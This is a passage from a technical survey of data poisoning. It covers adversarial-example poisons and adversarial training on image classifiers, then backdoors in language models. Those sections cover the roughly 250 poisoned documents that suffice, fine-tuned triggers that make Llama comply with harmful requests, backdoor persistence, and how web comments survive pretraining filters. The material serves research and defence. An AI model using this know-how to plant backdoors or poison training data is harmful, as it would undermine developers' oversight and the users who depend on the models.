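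If the attacker moves every fragile feature in the training data by 0.02 against the label, the features' means become −0.01 in the first group and 0.01 in the second. A learner with unlimited data of this kind gives the 40,000 features weights of the right size but the wrong sign. The resulting rule misclassifies 91 per cent of ordinary inputs.

Pushing the fragile features towards the correct label does less harm. Their means triple, so the learner relies on them too much, but the clean error rises only to 1.6 per cent. Neural networks can lose more accuracy from such reinforcement, because they may rely on the added pattern alone. In one of Tao and colleagues' tests, all training pictures of the same class received the same faint random pattern, and the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 93 to 12 per cent.

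### Adversarial examples as poison

An attacker can use evasion methods to find fragile features. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues trained a network, turned the training pictures into adversarial examples against it, kept the original labels, and trained a new network on the altered pictures. With a perturbation radius of 8/255, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 94.56 to 6.25 per cent.

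Random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10 per cent accuracy, so the new network had learned something systematically wrong. An altered picture of a dog might contain the fragile features of a cat but keep the label "dog". A network trained on many such pictures learns to associate cat features with the label "dog", and then classifies ordinary cats as dogs.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Fowl and colleagues labelled each altered picture with the class that the first network had wrongly assigned to it. These labels look wrong to a person, but the relabelled pictures were useful for training, so they must contain real information about their new classes.

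In tests by Zhu and colleagues, adversarial examples made with one network also worked as poison on networks of a different design, reducing the accuracy of four other modern networks to between 11 and 24 per cent. They had little effect on a simple three-layer network, which reached 61 per cent accuracy compared with 62 on clean data. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons That Are Learned Faster Are More Effective*, found that stronger, more transferable adversarial attacks did not produce stronger poison. They also found that one leading poison was seven times less effective if training stopped after eight passes through the data.

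Researchers disagree about what all successful poisons have in common. One explanation is that they add shortcuts, patterns so simple that a linear rule can use them to separate the classes. Zhu and colleagues object that some effective poisons, including adversarial examples, are hardly easier to separate linearly than clean pictures. They propose that poison weakens the statistical dependence between a network's representations of clean and altered pictures. Among the poisons they compared, those that reduced this dependence more also tended to reduce accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.78). This correlation does not show which causes the other, but the poison they designed to reduce the dependence was the most damaging under ordinary training.

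### Why adversarial training is a defence

Tao and colleagues proved that a defence against evasion also limits the harm from this kind of poisoning. Let P be the clean distribution and P̃ the altered one, at a W∞ distance of at most δ_train. Each clean picture x then has an altered partner x̃ with the same label y, no farther away than δ_train. (Tao and colleagues count a changed label as an infinite distance.) Starting from x̃, the clean picture x is therefore one of the permitted alterations, and for any classifier f

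ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ max over ‖d‖ ≤ δ_train of ℓ(f(x̃ + d), y).

Averaging over all pairs gives

(clean loss of f on P) ≤ (robust loss of f on P̃ at radius δ_train).

The analyst can estimate the right-hand side of this inequality from the poisoned data. Adversarial training fits the network to the worst permitted alteration of each training picture in order to make that side small. The inequality is the first step in the proof of the general theorem for both attacks, with δ_test set to zero.

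In the Gaussian example, adversarial training at radius 0.02 gives no weight to any feature whose mean is no larger than 0.02, so it drops the 40,000 reversed features and uses only the strong one. The clean error is 15.9 per cent, just below the robust loss of 16.4 per cent on the altered data. If the attacker reinforces the fragile features instead of reversing them, adversarial training reduces their means from 0.03 to 0.01 and almost recovers the best rule for clean data.

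Tao and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and on two classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures. They used five alterations of their own and, except in the first row below, a sixth by other researchers. Each range runs from the most to the least harmful alteration for that training method. In the first row, the radius limits the length of the whole change, with colour values rescaled to between 0 and 1. In the other rows, it limits the change to each colour value.

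| Data and radius | Ordinary training, clean data | Ordinary training, altered data | Adversarial training, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, length 0.5** | 93.0% | 11.6–72.9% | 86.0–89.2% |
| **CIFAR-10, 8/255** | 94.6% | 9.4–61.4% | 82.8–86.7% |
| **CIFAR-10, 0.032, older network** | 91.4% | 11.1–67.5% | 76.7–81.3% |
| **Two classes from ImageNet, 0.1** | 96.0% | 48–84% | 84–93% |

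Adversarial training lowers accuracy even when nobody has altered the data. In the second row's setting, it reaches 85.2 per cent on clean data, about nine points below ordinary training. Its accuracy on the poisoned data is therefore close to what it would have reached without the poison. Random noise of the same size barely helps, because it is very unlikely to move an altered picture back towards the clean one. Adding clean pictures to the training set does help, as Tao and colleagues found on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

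The proof requires a training radius at least as large as the attacker's, but a smaller one often works. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) describes poisons as fragile even when the training radius is smaller than the attacker's. When Tao and colleagues altered pictures by a length of 0.5, the best training radius was between about 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the alteration.

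### Poison that survives adversarial training

The inequality limits the clean loss only if the robust loss on the altered data is small. Networks trained adversarially on clean CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255 withstand strong attacks on about 47 per cent of test pictures. If the altered data are equally hard, the theorem guarantees a clean accuracy of about 47 per cent, far below the 83 to 87 per cent in the experiments. An attacker can make the classes hard to tell apart, which raises the right-hand side of the inequality without violating it.

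Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, used such "entangled features" to challenge the consensus that adversarial training protects against poisoning whenever its radius is at least as large as the poison's. Zhu and colleagues later compared this poison with others on CIFAR-10. Error-minimising noise makes pictures so easy to fit that the network learns little besides the noise, and its stabilised version is designed to remain effective under adversarial training. All the poisons have radius 8/255, and the table's columns give the training radius in units of 1/255.

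| Training data | 0 (ordinary training) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 94.5% | 92.0% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| **Error-minimising noise** | 24.2% | 52.8% | 84.3% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| **Stabilised error-minimising noise** | 14.8% | 19.4% | 29.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| **Entangled features** | 92.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 75.7% |
| **Zhu and colleagues' poison** | 10.0% | 17.4% | 31.8% | 45.6% | 70.6% |

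Entangled features hardly affect ordinary training, but they lower an adversarially trained network's accuracy by 9 to 12 points at every radius in the table. Zhu and colleagues' poison also works at every radius, and it lowers an adversarially trained network's accuracy by about 15 points even when the two radii are equal. But a company that wants to use the pictures has a countermeasure that takes less computation. Strong JPEG compression, which discards faint detail, restored accuracy to above 80 per cent for every poison in one of their comparisons. Clean pictures reached about 83 per cent after the same treatment.

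Two recent papers give more optimistic assessments of protecting photographs. With the poison in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), adversarial training at 8/255 still reaches 79.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.6 per cent on clean data, but the paper counts the computation that training requires as a practical victory. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5 per cent under adversarial training, 21.5 points below training on the original pictures. Part of that gap arises because adversarial training ordinarily lowers accuracy. The same paper points out that owners are at a basic disadvantage because they cannot improve the protection after publishing the pictures, while anyone who has copied them can wait for a better countermeasure.

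### Poison aimed at test-time robustness

Adversarial training is meant to protect a network against evasion as well as to recover its accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network trained this way on poisoned data still withstands evasion. They found that reinforcing fragile features, the less harmful alteration in the earlier example, becomes the more dangerous one.

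Suppose the attacker moves all the features in that example by 0.02 towards the correct label. The strong feature now has mean 1.02 and the fragile ones 0.03. Adversarial training at radius 0.02 in effect subtracts 0.02 from each mean, which leaves the true values, 1 and 0.01. The learner therefore learns the best rule for clean data, which uses all 40,000 fragile features. Its clean error is 1.3 per cent, but an attacker who can move each feature of a test input by 0.02 raises this to 91 per cent. A rule that used only the strong feature would have an error of 16.4 per cent under the same attack.

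A training radius of 0.03 removes the fragile features again. To remove them in this model, the training radius must be at least the attacker's radius plus the size of a fragile feature. Any smaller radius leaves every fragile feature in use.

Tao and colleagues prove that twice the attacker's radius is enough for data of any kind. The robust loss on the clean data at radius δ is at most the robust loss on the altered data at radius 2δ, by the first step in the proof of the general theorem with both radii equal to δ. As before, the guarantee is useful only if the analyst can make the loss on the altered data small.

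On CIFAR-10, reinforcing fragile features by up to 8/255 had both effects that the Gaussian model predicts. In classifiers adversarially trained at 8/255, it raised clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary pictures) from 82.2 to 88.1 per cent and lowered accuracy under a strong combination of evasion attacks from 47.0 to 35.4 per cent. The same pattern appeared on three other datasets. An analyst who checked only clean accuracy would think the data had improved. Increasing the training radius to 14/255 restored accuracy under attack to 48.6 per cent but reduced clean accuracy to 80.0 per cent. Older poisons designed to reduce clean accuracy had little effect on robustness in these tests.

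*Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) targets networks with ordinary training. The poison leads the network to fit each training picture with low loss, but the loss rises steeply around it. Ordinarily trained networks have no resistance to changes of 8/255 even when their data are clean, so the damage shows up only under much smaller changes or random noise.

Altering the training pictures left one network's accuracy at 72 per cent on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but the smallest change that could fool the network shrank from 0.28 to 0.09 per cent of the picture's size. On CIFAR-10, altering the training pictures by 3/255 reduced another network's accuracy from 71 to 21 per cent when an attacker could change each colour value of a test picture by a single step. Accuracy under random Gaussian noise fell from 80 to 45 per cent, so the poison can also make a network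 fail when nobody is attacking it.

The poison is easier to notice on CIFAR-10 than on TinyImageNet because it also lowers accuracy on clean images by 5 to 14 points. Adversarial training roughly doubled the smallest change that fools a poisoned CIFAR-10 network, from 0.39 to 0.79 per cent, but the figure was 1.24 per cent for a network trained normally on clean data. A training method that directly penalises steep changes in the loss raised it to 1.54 per cent, but with an accuracy of only 71 per cent. The clean comparison network was 81 per cent accurate, while Zhu and colleagues' network of the same type reached 94 per cent, so the poison could affect well-trained networks differently.

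### A few pictures changed without limit

The proof that adversarial training helps depends on a small W∞ distance. A single drastic change to a picture can make this distance large, and a false label makes it infinite. A 3 × 3 pixel sticker affects only 27 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, but it can change each of them by the full 255 steps, about 32 times the usual radius. Training against all changes of that size would be pointless, because they can turn any picture into any other.

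A weaker guarantee survives if the loss simply counts errors. Suppose the attacker replaces a share ε of the pictures with anything and moves the rest by at most δ_train. Pairing clean and altered pictures as before gives

(clean error of f) ≤ (robust loss of f on the altered data) + ε,

because in the worst case f gets every replaced picture wrong.

This guarantee has three gaps. A few forgeries can still pull a network far from the rule with the fewest errors, as happened to the spam filter trained on the Enron messages. An extra error of ε can also fall entirely on one rare class. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the clean distribution, so it does not apply to a picture that contains a backdoor's trigger.

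Adversarial training can give forged examples more influence, because it trains the network on the version of each example that the network fits worst. In Bennouna and colleagues' experiment with randomly flipped labels, adversarial training did slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Backdoors

Adversarial training can make a network more vulnerable to backdoors. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a small sticker on 5 per cent of the training pictures without changing any labels. The backdoor succeeded when the network assigned a test picture with the sticker to the attacker's chosen class. Adversarial training raised the success rate from 64.1 to 99.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9 to 65.4 per cent on ImageNet.

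According to Weng and colleagues, this happens because adversarial training stops a network from using fragile features. The network then relies more on strong, visible patterns, such as a sticker that always occurs with the same label. The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) found this explanation more illuminating than a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness. Weng and colleagues also found an exception to it, in which adversarial training made a backdoor more effective even though its trigger, a small region of the picture with the blue removed, was much less visible.

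Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, found the opposite. In their test, a backdoor that always worked after ordinary training succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time after adversarial training. As the poisoned share grew, the network's training error rose from 2 to 33 per cent, which suggests that it no longer fitted the poisoned examples. An analyst could therefore treat a high training error as a possible sign of poisoning.

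Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, reconcile some of these results. They show that the outcome depends on the kind and size of change the network is trained to withstand:

- **Small patches.** Training against limited changes to colour values did not help at radii up to 12/255, where a patch on CIFAR-10 pictures still worked every time. At 16/255 the backdoor almost disappeared, but clean accuracy fell to about 70 per cent. Training against slight shifts in the positions of pixels, which distort the patch, cut the success rate from 100 to 3 per cent and left a clean accuracy of 84 per cent.
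- **Faint patterns over the whole picture.** Training against changes of only 4/255 to the colour values cut the success rate from 98.5 to 4.6 per cent. Training against shifted pixels did not work well here.

An analyst usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the average backdoor success rate fell from 97 to 2.4 per cent, and average accuracy on clean pictures fell from 94 to 82 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, one backdoor still succeeded 23 per cent of the time.

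Adversarial training can fail against a backdoor even when the trigger is faint. The backdoor in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) uses a special kind of adversarial perturbation as its trigger. Adversarial training made three types of network much more resistant to evasion without lowering this backdoor's success rate.

Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapt adversarial training to defend against poisoned data. During training, a simulated attacker poisons part of the data to make the network misclassify chosen targets, and the network learns to classify both the poisoned examples and the targets correctly. They report that this protects better against targeted poisoning and backdoors than adversarial training designed for evasion, and reduces accuracy less.

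## Language models trained on text that anyone can write

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Most of that text comes from public web pages, so anyone who writes on such a page may be contributing to a model's training data, and the collection is too large for people to read and check in full.

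Poisoned text can plant a backdoor in a model or make it worse at predicting text in general. In experiments so far, planting a backdoor has taken roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the size of the training set, while the general loss of quality depends on the fraction of the training set that is poisoned.

### Poison first, trigger later

An ordinary evasion attack exploits a weakness that the model already has. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the weakness during training and must later put a trigger in the model's input to exploit it. Both steps are necessary because a clean model has learned no special response to the trigger, and a poisoned model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

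Such an attack barely raises the clean error. Suppose a poisoned model gives a wrong answer whenever the trigger is present and otherwise answers as a clean model would. If a share p of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, the clean error rises by at most p. If the trigger is a nonsense phrase that occurs in one prompt in a billion, a test on a million ordinary prompts has about one chance in a thousand of including it.

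Researchers measure a backdoor's attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. The robust loss would also reveal a backdoor if the permitted alterations included adding the trigger. But an analyst who doesn't know the trigger has to search for it, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences.

### The same 250 documents at every size

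In earlier experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, typically 0.1 per cent, which is 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data, and ran each test three times, for a total of 72 models.

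The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured it by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the perplexity of the model's text was more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, but this gave it no visible protection.

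In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the success rate again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. They also started the poisoning from three points in Pythia's original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. About four fully poisoned batches were enough for the attack to work at each point.

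On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one.

### Backdoors planted during fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Souly and colleagues poisoned this stage too. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. In a formula they fitted to the results, a success rate of 80 per cent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. (They warn that other formulas would fit about as well.)

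OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result with the switch to German. The success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. But the number needed does depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate by a factor of 16, the number fell from 90 to 20.

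Choosing between models by their scores on clean tests can mean picking one with a backdoor, as a check on the Llama model shows. A version fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It also answered 75 per cent of 100 easy science questions correctly, compared with 50 per cent for a version fine-tuned without poison and 95 per cent for the original. Souly and colleagues suspect that the poisoned version did better than the unpoisoned one because its training data were more varied.

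### How long a backdoor lasts

Further training on clean text weakens a backdoor. In the Pythia experiments, the backdoor's success rate started near 100 per cent and fell slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps. How fast it fell depended on how the poisoned data had been spread through the earlier batches, and Souly and colleagues could not explain why. When they put all the poisoned data at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

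Training directly against the planted behaviour works much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero for Pythia. A developer can do the same for harmful requests, which safety training targets anyway, but it is harder to do for a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

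The evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, the full series of steps that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this on their 72 models. They cite work by Yiming Zhang and others (2024) in which backdoors that made models produce gibberish survived post-training, but backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests mostly did not. They also cite Evan Hubinger and others (2024), who planted backdoors after pretraining and found that these lasted longer in larger models.

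Post-training can even make a backdoor work more often. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter model with a backdoor meant for agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. The attack succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time after pretraining, but between 20 and 24 per cent of the time after each of three stages of post-training. These figures come from a single training run, and an attack counted as successful if any of 32 attempts worked. The poison made up 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents.

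People have since applied the figure of 250 well beyond what the experiments support. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, tells businesses that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. Souly and colleagues tested that number only for making models produce gibberish, and on models far smaller than the leading ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the result makes such poisoning more plausible but does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. More complex behaviour may well take more examples.

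### How a fixed count fits a theory of shares

The theorems on poisoned samples all concern the share ε. In the spam filter's newsletter example, the attacker had to match the number of correctly labelled copies, which grows with the training set. But clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so the attacker has almost no correct examples to match.

A model with a single adjustable weight w shows the difference. Let w = 1 mean that the trigger fully produces the planted behaviour and w = 0 that it has no effect. Suppose k poisoned documents pull w towards 1, m clean documents that happen to contain the trigger pull it towards 0, and training adds a penalty λw² for each of the N documents in the collection. The total to minimise is

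k(w − 1)² + mw² + λNw²,

and the minimum is at

w = k/(k + m + λN).

Suppose that k = 250, there is no penalty, and the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one clean document in a million. In a collection of 100 million documents, the phrase occurs in 100 clean documents and w is 0.71. In a collection of 2 billion, it occurs in 2,000 and w is 0.11. To keep w constant for such a phrase, the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the collection, as the older theory would suggest. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, w is 1 for a collection of any size.

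This formula cannot explain why 100 documents failed, because it implies that a single one would be enough when nothing opposes it. But training approaches the minimum in small steps. If each poisoned document closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap, w reaches 0.63 after 100 documents and 0.92 after 250, no matter how much clean text comes in between. The required number then depends on the learning rate, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Souly and colleagues similarly suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. They found that packing many poisoned examples into the same batch, which gives fewer steps for the same amount of poison, made each example less effective.

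Backdoors wear down, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. If clean text without the trigger had no effect on w, a backdoor would last for ever. In a real network the same parameters serve many purposes, so learning ordinary text also disturbs what the network has learned about the trigger. In the 72 models, the poison was scattered throughout training and kept renewing the association. The larger models may also have learned faster from each example, which would offset some of the dilution. The fine-tuning experiments give clearer evidence about dilution, because they varied the amount of data a hundredfold with the same model.

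None of this contradicts the lethal dose conjecture. Under that conjecture, the number of poisoned examples that the best possible defence tolerates can grow with the training set, but these models had no defence.

### A neuron that learns to detect the trigger

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer another explanation, based on the features a network learns to detect. Their clean data form two Gaussian groups. The attacker takes some examples from the first group (a share ε of the whole dataset), shifts them by a distance s in a fixed direction, and gives them the second group's label. The shift is the trigger and is perpendicular to the line between the two centres. The distance s is measured in standard deviations of the clean data in the direction of the shift.

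A linear classifier trained by least squares gives the trigger direction a weight proportional to εs. The trigger moves a test input by s in that direction, so it changes the input's score by an amount proportional to εs². For the attack to work equally well with less poison, εs² must stay constant, so s must grow like ε^(−1/2) as ε shrinks.

Seddik and Seddik then add one term to the classifier, the square of the input's position along a direction u:

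f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + (β/2)⟨u, x⟩² + c.

If u is the trigger direction, training on the poisoned data makes β proportional to εs². For an input with the trigger, the squared term contributes another factor of s², so the score changes by an amount proportional to εs⁴. The required trigger strength therefore grows only like ε^(−1/4) as ε falls. When the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear classifier but only about three times as strong for the quadratic one.

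For groups whose centres are four standard deviations apart, their formulas for small ε give these strengths for a success rate of 90 per cent:

| Corruption share ε | Linear classifier | Quadratic neuron |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5%** | 23 | 5.7 |
| **0.005%** | 232 | 18 |

In both cases, clean accuracy does not change to first order in ε, because the poison shifts the two groups' scores in ways that cancel.

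The analysis sets u equal to the trigger direction in advance. When Seddik and Seddik let ordinary training choose u, its overlap with the trigger was 60 to 95 per cent of the maximum. Their experiments gave exponents close to −1/4 and −1/2, but the training points were random draws from Gaussian groups fitted to three picture collections, not the pictures themselves. The poisoned share of the first group was at least 1 per cent, thousands of times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest models.

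Seddik and Seddik present the result as a theoretical counterpart to the fixed count of poisoned examples, but it only partly explains that count. If the number of poisoned examples stays the same while the data grow 20-fold, poisoning the quadratic neuron still requires a trigger 2.1 times as strong, and poisoning the linear classifier requires one 4.5 times as strong. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and did not need a stronger one.

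The difference comes from the clean data. In the Gaussian model, every clean point varies a little in the trigger's direction, so every one counteracts a large weight there, as the m clean documents that contain the phrase do. The required shift, measured in the original units, is proportional to the clean data's standard deviation in that direction, so it approaches zero as the variation disappears, whatever the share of poison. A phrase that never occurs in clean text is close to this limit. (The paper's text says that directions with large variation are easier to attack, but its formula implies the opposite.)

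### When a stronger trigger is a weaker attack

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) also study two Gaussian groups, but they fix the strength of the trigger at test time. For example, a sticker on a road sign has a limited size, but the attacker can exaggerate it in the training pictures. They analyse linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, when the data have about as many dimensions as examples.

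The success rate first rises with the strength s of the training trigger and then falls. For squared loss, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger direction has the form

as/(b + cs²),

which peaks at s = √(b/c). A classifier can fit strongly marked examples with a small weight. If the training trigger has strength 5, a weight of 0.2 produces a full response to it, but a test trigger of strength 0.5 then produces only a tenth of that response. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the trigger has the same strength in training and testing, so the problem does not arise.

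Clean accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger, because poisoned examples that are easy to tell apart from the rest interfere less with the rule for ordinary inputs. Flynn and colleagues also found the peak in attack success and the rise in clean accuracy in a neural network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 pictures, with 5 per cent of them poisoned.

A written phrase is either present or absent, so the peak has no direct counterpart in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Another of Flynn and colleagues' results is relevant to them. For squared loss, the attacker's best trigger direction is the one in which clean data vary least. If both that variation and the penalty on large weights approach zero, the share of poison almost cancels out of their formula for the trigger's weight, just as N cancels out of k/(k + m + λN) when m and λ are zero.

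Both theories therefore support the view that a backdoor takes few poisoned examples because clean data constrain the model so little in the trigger's direction. Neither theory yields the number 250 or includes the gradual forgetting that occurs in real training.

### How ordinary quality falls

A campaign to make models worse in general cannot rely on a rare trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this kind of harm in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. They trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with gibberish or with text that switched language, and compared each with a model of the same design trained without the poison, at the same stage of training. The poisoned examples contained a trigger, but the comparison used only clean text.

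The measure was the relative rise in perplexity,

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model)/(perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

Over the range tested, Δ was approximately Cε^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length.

This is surprising because a smooth model predicts a = 2. Training on a mixture minimises (1 − ε) times the clean loss plus ε times the poison loss, which moves the parameters away from the clean optimum by an amount proportional to ε. The slope of the clean loss is zero at that optimum, so the move raises the clean loss only in proportion to ε². For example, if a share ε of the readings lies at a distance b from the true mean, the squared error of the average rises by ε²b². Halder and colleagues prove that a = 2 is the only typical outcome when the losses are smooth and the optimum is well defined, so a non-integer exponent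 means that one of these conditions fails.

They show how it can fail when extreme values are common and the learner limits their effect. Suppose the probability that a clean value exceeds u falls like u^(−q), and the learner clips every value at a cutoff τ. A smaller q means that extreme values are more frequent.

1. Clipping removes genuine extreme values, which biases the estimate by an amount of order τ^(−(q−1)). A higher cutoff reduces this bias.
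2. Poisoned values can be as large as τ, so they move the estimate by an amount of order ετ. A higher cutoff increases this effect.
3. The two errors are equal when τ is of order ε^(−1/q). The estimate is then off by an amount of order ε^(1−1/q), and the loss rises like the square of that, ε^(2−2/q).

Ignoring constants, the best cutoff for q = 2 and ε = 0.01 is 10, and each error is 0.1. The harm is proportional to ε when q = 2, so reducing the poison by a factor of 100 reduces the harm by a factor of 100, compared with 10,000 in a smooth model. As q grows and extreme values become rare, the exponent of ε approaches 2. The error before squaring, ε^(1−1/q), has the same form as the limit that Diakonikolas and Kane give for estimating a mean when only the k-th moment is bounded, with q in place of k.

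This calculation assumes plenty of data for every parameter. Halder and colleagues also solve a model in which each example informs only one of many coordinates, and each coordinate receives just a few examples. A poisoned coordinate then has little clean data to offset the poison. Most coordinates receive no poison, but a share of order ε does, and each of those has a squared error of order τ². Since the harm from clipping is now of order τ^(−q), the best cutoff is of order ε^(−1/(q+2)), and the exponent becomes q/(q + 2).

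| Tail exponent q | Harm grows like: plenty of data | Harm grows like: few examples per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | ε | ε^0.5 |
| **3** | ε^1.33 | ε^0.6 |
| **4** | ε^1.5 | ε^0.67 |

The connection to real language models is more tentative. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a limited time acts as the cutoff. A network learns slowly in directions where its loss surface is nearly flat, so a limited run does not finish learning the flattest ones. Measurements on one model with 168 million parameters suggest that many such directions exist. But the argument also assumes that training happens to stop near the point where the two kinds of error balance. A simpler cause is hard to rule out over a limited range of ε. A run that stops before reaching the optimum adds a term proportional to ε, and the sum of that term and one proportional to ε² can look like a power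 of ε between 1 and 2.

The share of poisoned text needed for a backdoor barely raises perplexity, whichever exponent is right. At a share of 0.00016 per cent, with C = 1 and an exponent of one half, perplexity would rise by about 0.13 per cent. With an exponent of 1 it would rise by 0.00016 per cent, and a developer who monitored overall quality would not notice.

### From a web page to a training set

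In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. Text that an outsider posts on the web gets there only if a crawler copies the page and the developer's filters keep the text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would happen to comments on other people's pages.

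The researchers took about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced existing comments with their own text in the stored copies, without posting anything on real websites. They then ran the pages through the software that prepared Dolma 3, an open training collection. Comments appeared on 3.4 per cent of the pages, 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13 per cent as the share of pages from which an inserted comment would reach the training data.

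Most of the losses occur because most pages have no comments. On pages with comments, about 4 per cent of the insertions would reach the training set. Still, 0.13 per cent of the archive's pages would be about twice the number of Wikipedia pages in Dolma 3. Advertisements also let outsiders place text on other people's pages, but they were harmless because their content never reached the extracted text.

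Graf and colleagues calculate that getting 250 poisoned documents into training data would take between 100,000 and a million attempts. This estimate combines two studies that used very different poison. Their comments averaged about 38 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only a few per cent as much text. The 0.13 per cent figure comes from a single set of filters, and some sites have protections against automated posting that are not visible in a stored page. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of false claims written in ordinary language.

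To measure the effect of such comments, they trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing a little poison that favoured one of two rival companies or products. The poison had no trigger. They then tested whether the model preferred the favoured name in new questions. The table shows the shift in that preference, in percentage points, when 0.1 per cent of the training tokens were poisoned. Instruction tuning here means fine-tuning on clean examples of helpful and safe answers.

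| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Part of the shift that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **65 million** | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| **150 million** | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| **260 million** | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| **709 million** | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| **1.3 billion** | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Instruction tuning weakened the effect in every model, and more so in the larger ones. The shifts that remained in the two largest models are small for a test with 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of names. This trend is encouraging, but Hubinger and others found that backdoors last longer in larger models. The two studies planted different behaviours and poisoned the models at different stages, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

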